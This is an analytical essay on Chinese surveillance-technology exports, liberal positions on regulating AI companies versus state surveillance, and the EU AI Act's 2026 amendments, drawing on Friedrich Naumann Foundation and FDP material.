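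Hikvision sells cameras, often with facial recognition. It won government contracts worth at least $275 million for surveillance in Xinjiang, where China represses the Uyghurs and other Muslims. It also sells widely in democracies. According to the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, 73 per cent of local councils in the United Kingdom used equipment from Hikvision or another Chinese maker, Dahua.

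China also tries to change the rules of the internet. In 2019 and 2020 Huawei proposed a new technical foundation called New IP at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. ICANN, the body that manages domain names, warned that it would tie internet addresses closely to individual users. Any device along the route could then be used to identify who was doing what, which would build a form of real-name registration into the network. The ITU's study groups declined to adopt the proposal in December 2020. Huawei and China returned in 2022 with IPv6+, which Huawei presents as a gradual extension of the existing internet but Mok considers similar to New IP. China has so far had much less success exporting its standards than its equipment.

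### How much depends on the buyer

The foundation published the English edition, *The everything everywhere censorship in China* (2023), with a subtitle saying that China "is exporting its model of Internet governance". Mok was more cautious at the launch in Taipei, where he said that the Great Firewall was not easy to export and that almost no other country could copy China's model, according to the foundation's *Breakfast Talk and Publication Launch with Charles Mok*. China started early and owns its networks, while most governments would have to impose control on an internet that grew up without it. For example, Cambodia's plan to route all traffic through a national gateway ran into delays.

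Part of that answer now looks too optimistic. According to documents leaked in September 2025, the Chinese company Geedge Networks had sold censorship and monitoring systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, has close ties to the company. Countries that may be unable to reproduce China's whole system can apparently still buy a substantial part of it.

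| Buyer | Technology | Use or result |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Alibaba's city brain | Traffic management |
| Uganda and Zambia | Huawei networks and technical staff | Staff reportedly helped security forces spy on political opponents |
| British councils and police | Hikvision and Dahua cameras | Ordinary video surveillance; in 2022 the government banned new Hikvision cameras from its buildings |
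| Pakistan | Geedge's filtering system | National blocking and monitoring of internet traffic |

Pakistan's government has used surveillance technology from several countries, most of them democracies, which suggests that its own demand drives repression more than any one foreign supplier does. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that the country's first national firewall used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. The Chinese company Geedge supplied the next version, with components from American and French firms. The authorities also intercepted phone calls and messages with a system from the German company Utimaco.

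Kerley (2022) supports this view in *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, noting that smart cities are a global phenomenon, not just a Chinese export, and that weak oversight and existing illiberal trends can make their risks worse. Countries that are only partly democratic are therefore especially vulnerable, whoever sells them the equipment. Liyanage makes a stronger claim, linking Chinese AI to a search for "precision authoritarianism" that can be exported worldwide. But knowing that a system can be exported is not enough to predict how a foreign government will use it.

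But the seller's conduct also matters. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted messages and track political opponents by their phone locations. If that is right, the employees took part in the repression. Mok accepts that American and Israeli companies have also sold surveillance technology to authoritarian states, but argues that Chinese companies need not fear a backlash at home. This is a real difference, though public pressure did not prevent the Western sales to Pakistan.

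The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the subtitle makes. Chinese companies make surveillance cheaper and easier to obtain, and sometimes directly help carry it out, but the buyer's laws and politics largely determine whom it harms. A ban on Chinese equipment mainly addresses a different risk, that Beijing could gain access to the data. A British council that replaces its Hikvision cameras with European ones reduces that risk but still films the same people.

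### Mok's advice to democracies and companies

Mok ends with eight recommendations, which are his own rather than the foundation's. He asks democratic governments to resist "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own part of the internet, and to assess the worldwide effects of internet laws before passing them. He also asks them to agree common rules on data protection and exchange, and to do more in the bodies that set technical standards. He wants companies, engineers and civil society to keep their say in running the internet alongside governments. Finally, he proposes public support for privacy and anti-censorship tools, and education and development aid that strengthen people's digital rights.

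Mok also criticizes democracies in his advice on assessing new laws. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to remove illegal content quickly, and Mok thinks such laws give autocrats a precedent for censorship. He makes a similar point about proposals in the EU, Britain and elsewhere to give authorities access to private communications. Autocrats would probably censor and spy anyway, as he partly concedes, but they can now say that democracies did it first. The harm these laws might do at home is a stronger objection to them than the precedent they set.

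Mok also recommends targeted sanctions against surveillance technology from authoritarian states, but only when the suppliers act on those states' behalf. That condition would protect ordinary Chinese businesses from a general ban, but it can be difficult to prove. Hikvision's contracts in Xinjiang are publicly documented, while the American officials who accused Huawei kept their evidence secret.

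The most demanding recommendation for companies is to build privacy into their products and apply the same standard everywhere. Apple could hardly do that in China, where the law requires it to keep Chinese users' data in the country and the government refused to allow the encryption technology Apple uses elsewhere. A company that followed Mok's advice might have to leave China, as Google's search engine did. Mok would probably accept that, since he thinks concessions to Beijing rarely work in the long run.

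The foundation has since looked more at what happens outside China, as in its study of Chinese repression in Germany. According to the foundation's *Digital Dystopia* (2025), its Taipei hub held a panel in February 2025 on surveillance, manipulation and the loss of civil liberties. The speakers discussed state surveillance, data privacy and rules for AI and online platforms, focusing mainly on the EU and Taiwan.

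## Rules for AI companies, and whether they fit with limits on the state

### What the foundation has said about the AI Act

The foundation has praised the AI Act in its own name, though only in passing. Its *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Human Rights Monitoring* (2025), which introduces a policy brief, lists the Act among the EU's strengths, along with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The foundation calls them "robust regulatory frameworks" that help the EU set standards for AI. This is weak evidence of a position on companies, because the brief is about human rights work and someone can approve of the Act as a whole while still thinking it too burdensome for a firm with ten employees.

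In *Democracy and AI*, written for the foundation's website, van Doren (2024) complains that people exaggerate either the threats of AI or its benefits, and borrows a more general standard from the German Ethics Council. The standard is whether an application expands or diminishes "human authorship", roughly people's ability to act on their own reasons and take responsibility. Because the standard concerns the effect on the person, a company's hiring software could fail it just as a police database could.

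### What the Forum and the FDP want

The foundation supported the European Liberal Forum's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the imprint says the views are the authors' alone. *Designing Europe's Future*, a collection edited for the Forum by Cappelletti, Schulz and Borgne (2025), openly criticises the AI Act. Maartje Schulz, who manages research at the Forum, credits the Act with "admirable intentions" but writes that it has created uncertainty and high reporting burdens, which can put off investors. Schulz still wants guardrails, as long as they do not stifle innovation. In the foreword, Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament who leads the ALDE party, asks for less red tape and more trust in people and innovation.

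The FDP is blunter. On 10 February 2025, two weeks before the federal election, its parliamentary leader Christian Dürr called the EU's approach "Überregulierung", or overregulation. According to the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), he said the business model should come first and regulation afterwards. He blamed "Europe" and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, although the FDP had belonged to the German government that voted for the Act.

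One of Dürr's two specific demands was to keep research and development free of regulatory requirements. This would change less than it seems, because the Act already exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions.

The other demand was to exempt base models, which the Act calls general-purpose models, and to regulate only finished products. That would mainly help the biggest developers; Dürr's example was OpenAI. A start-up that builds hiring software on somebody else's model would still have to document its product, but the model's developer would no longer have to give the start-up the information it needs.

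### The case for lighter rules

Small firms have the best reason to complain, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and documenting a system cost a hypothetical €200,000, that would be a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in €2 million, but only a ten-thousandth for one that takes in €2 billion. EU lawmakers accept the general point. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, they write that compliance has been "heavier than expected" and that the duty to train staff in AI weighed particularly on smaller enterprises. However, they attribute the unexpected burden to late technical standards and late national authorities, so the burden does not show that the duties themselves were wrong.

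Lawmakers also misjudge products that do not exist yet. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act also had no specific ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, until lawmakers added one in 2026. But these apps also show the risk of waiting for a business model to appear before regulating it, because the people in the pictures were harmed in the meantime.

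Another concern is dependence on foreign technology. In the Forum's collection, Antonios Nestoras writes that in 2024 Europe had less than 7 per cent of global private investment in AI and less than 5 per cent of the computing capacity for the most advanced models. If Europe cannot build such systems, it will have less power to decide how they are used. The German argument about Palantir showed that this dependence matters for surveillance too. Lighter rules are only one possible remedy. Nestoras wants public computing infrastructure, shared data and better government purchasing, which would mean a more active state.

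Critics dispute the premise that rules slow innovation. Laukyte and Serra-Vidal (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, cite aviation and pharmaceuticals to argue that well-designed regulation is the foundation of innovation. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft has one main use, while the uses of a language model change from month to month. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act Can Be Simplified Without Losing Its Protective Effect*, which draws partly on 15 interviews, proposes a compromise that would make the Act clearer and more coherent while keeping its protections. That would address the complaint about uncertainty, but not Dürr's objection to regulating base models at all.

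### AI that helps people watch the state

The foundation's best argument for leaving room for AI is that citizens can use it too. Nikolai Horn and Matthieu Binder of iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, collected the 30 cases in the study that the foundation presented in 2024. One is Dozorro, software that looks for public contracts in Ukraine that are prone to corruption. The public benefits from this scrutiny of how officials spend money.

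Another case is closer to the surveillance the foundation worries about. According to van Doren, the German system KriminelleNetzwerke uses pattern recognition to help investigators uncover corruption and billing fraud in healthcare. The technique resembles the automated data analysis in the police bills of 2026, so a liberal who accepts one and rejects the other would have to ask whose data the software searches and on what suspicion. The study was designed to find successful uses, so it shows what AI can do for democracy but not how often it succeeds.

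The foundation's Human Rights Hub and the Geneva Human Rights Platform held a more practical workshop in Geneva on 8 July 2025, the opening day of the AI for Good summit. Participants tried AI-supported simulations based on the UN human rights office's National Recommendations Tracking Database and experimented with generative AI for monitoring human rights. Such tools could help a small organisation with thousands of reports to read.

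The participants worried mainly about data protection, bias and the lack of transparency and ethical safeguards in existing tools. They also asked for stronger guidance. So even the users the Friedrich Naumann Foundation most wants to help wanted more safeguards from developers. Michaela Lissowsky, who heads the hub, said the use of AI in human rights work must be "free from double standards". The foundation concluded from the exercises that human rights monitoring "cannot be outsourced to machines".

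### Restrict the state, leave development free

Liberals can try to combine the two positions by regulating uses of AI instead of inventions. Parliament would tightly restrict what the police, intelligence services and other authorities may do with AI, while companies could develop it freely but would be responsible for the harm their products cause. This is a reconstruction of the liberal position, and the foundation has not adopted it. Its practical advantage is that lawmakers can more easily define what a police force may do than predict every use of a new model.

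The formula runs into trouble when companies take part in surveillance themselves.

### When a private firm builds the tool

If the law does not regulate developers until an authority wants to use their product, the technology may be on sale before parliament has discussed it, and the supplier will have a financial interest in what parliament decides.

The best liberal reply is to regulate what the state buys. The same face-matching software can find a suspect or sort family photographs, and its developer cannot control every later use. In *Governance of Data Purchases by European Intelligence Agencies*, the Berlin think tank interface asks for rules that apply before an agency signs a contract for commercial data, particularly when it tests new technology with a company. This is a sensible point to intervene. In 2022 interface reported that European services were buying tools for automated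 analysis, and sometimes finished intelligence without access to the underlying data. An agency that cannot see the data will struggle to check whether the supplier obtained them lawfully. Since the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, such rules would have to come mainly from national law.

The reply is weaker when building the product already intrudes on people's privacy. A company that collects millions of faces from the internet has affected those people's privacy even if no police force ever buys its product. The AI Act therefore forbids untargeted scraping for face databases, whoever does it. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among the banned practices, and that ban binds private employers. The FDP's Konstantin Kuhle made a similar judgement in 2020 when he attacked Clearview's app. Liberals who support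 these bans cannot also say that development should always be free, but they can still want light rules for everyone else, because the bans cover a few specific practices.

The German plan to let the Federal Criminal Police Office give companies personal data to train AI creates a further problem. Dürr wanted to protect the development phase from regulation, but under this plan that phase would use information that the state had collected about people.

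### When companies already have the data

A government that can demand a company's record of everyone's contacts does not need to keep its own. In Verfassungsblog's *Testing the Waters of Private Data Pools* (2024), André Bartsch and four co-authors propose that the general surveillance account cover such data. Their text reappeared as a book chapter in 2025, and the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law lists it among the key publications of its *Periodic Surveillance Barometer for Germany*.

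Bartsch and colleagues would measure state surveillance of company data by how often authorities obtain it, rather than counting every photograph on a social network, because the state learns something new only when it obtains the data. They would also give a surveillance power a higher severity score if the company data it can reach is more extensive or more revealing. Both steps would need better records, so they ask for new reporting duties for the authorities.

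Their reason is that a legal duty to store data may make little difference to the person concerned. German rules require telephone data to be stored for a few months, while online services often keep data for years because they need it for billing or can earn money from it. The police can rely on that data even if no law requires companies to store it. A messenger such as Signal, which stores only what it needs to operate, has little or nothing to hand over.

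Lukas Landerer, who helped develop the surveillance barometer, objected in a comment on the article. He agreed that companies keep most data without being told to, but argued that storage ordered by the state for security purposes is different in principle. It treats everybody's data as potential evidence, which he said conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier likewise saw the legal duty to store data as the infringement.

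These are good reasons to judge compulsory storage more harshly, but weaker reasons to leave out voluntary storage when measuring the total burden. A person whose messages the police read is no better off if the company stored them for advertising rather than because the law required it.

Liberals reply that the law should concentrate on access. Authorities would need a warrant, and the account would include each request. This works for formal requests, but an agency can also buy data. According to the think tank interface, European services buy datasets from brokers, sometimes by subscription, and some buy data on the dark web that may come from leaks or theft. It found no coherent law covering the whole process, from acquisition to deletion, in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain or the United States. An agency can buy data without sending an order to the company that first collected it,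 so an account based on such orders would miss the purchase. Liberals could close this gap without restricting ordinary businesses by requiring warrants for purchases and including the purchases in the account.

Limits on access still depend on the government that enforces them. A contributor to the same series on Verfassungsblog (2024) emphasised that the American government can reach data that US technology companies store in Europe. A German warrant requirement does not bind the American government. Nobody can obtain data that a company never collected, so privacy rules that make companies collect less also protect people from states, at some cost to the companies. Rules that force companies to store data are a much easier case for liberals, since abolishing them would reduce both surveillance and the burden on business.

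Even the wider account would leave out some monitoring. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR*, pointed out that the proposals of the time ignored monitoring in welfare, health, work, education and immigration administration unless the police or intelligence services could access the data. AI that checks benefit claims, for example, could affect many people who never come to the attention of the police.

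### When the customer is a foreign government

European parliaments cannot restrict Pakistan's intelligence services, only the companies that sell to them. The two liberal aims therefore conflict most clearly over export limits.

A free trader can object that licences cost money and delay sales, and that buyers may replace a banned European product with a Chinese one. Pakistan's switch from Canadian to Chinese filtering technology partly supports the second point.

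The best liberal reply is that freedom of trade has never included a right to help a government persecute people, and that liberals already accept controls on weapons. The EU's 2021 export regulation takes this approach by requiring licences for listed surveillance technology. Authorities can extend the requirement to unlisted products that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who learns of such a risk must report it, but most AI companies will never need a licence under the regulation.

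The effect of such controls is less certain. The Western components in Pakistan's Chinese system suggest that Western governments have some influence even over Chinese products, but only if they act together. A unilateral German ban would probably stop German companies from taking part without stopping the surveillance. A liberal who objects to complicity would still value that, though it is a smaller benefit than protecting the people under surveillance.

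### How the foundation handled the overlap in Taipei

In February 2025, Van Doren sat on the foundation's "Digital Dystopia" panel in Taipei with Taiwanese legal scholars, a civil-rights campaigner and two lawyers from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which has sued the platform X in Germany. The discussion began with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires large online platforms to reduce risks such as election disinformation. The foundation says enforcement of the DSA "remains weak", which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for light rules.

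Taiwan has no comparable law. The panellists thought it needed its own legislation, but warned that orders to remove content after a notification could lead to government overreach and the removal of lawful speech. The warning was more pressing because polls showed strong public support for direct government action against political disinformation.

On surveillance, the speakers criticised a Taiwanese amendment that requires the storage of network traffic data. The authorities do not have to tell people when they access the data, and Taiwan had no dedicated data protection authority to hold telecommunications companies to account. Simone Ruf, one of the German lawyers, presented "quick freeze" as an alternative, in which courts decide case by case how long data should be kept, so companies do not have to store everyone's data in advance.

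Quick freeze suits both parts of the liberal position because it requires less of companies and gives the state less data. A data protection authority does not suit both, because it would protect privacy by increasing the supervision of companies. The panel accepted both proposals. These were the speakers' views, but in its summary the foundation endorses the general approach by calling for a balance between civil liberties and the reduction of systemic risks. Dürr, by contrast, demanded in the same month that regulation should wait.

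### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider programme to simplify its laws. Members of the European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments leave the bans on surveillance in force but postpone many other duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
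|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, scraping for face databases and most live facial recognition by police | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

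Companies gained some lasting relief as well. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, and companies must still train staff, but no longer to a sufficient level of knowledge. Dürr did not get the main exemption he wanted, because base models remain regulated. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the result as neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. This seems right for most makers of high-risk systems, since they will face largely the same duties later.

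The delay benefits public authorities as well as companies, because the postponed chapter also contains duties for authorities that use high-risk systems, including the conditions on retrospective identification by the police. German and European data protection law still apply, but these conditions will not take effect until December 2027. If a system is on the market before then and its design does not change significantly, public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2030 to comply. The 2030 deadline predates the Omnibus, but suppliers now have 16 more months to bring out systems that benefit from it.

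The Omnibus gives police forces the same extension as the makers of recruitment software, although the lawmakers' argument about small firms does not apply to the police. A legislature that wanted to relieve companies and still restrict the state could have given the software makers more time and kept the original date for the police.

A separate proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). It could have a greater effect on the data that states can obtain from companies, because the GDPR governs what companies may collect and how long they may keep it.
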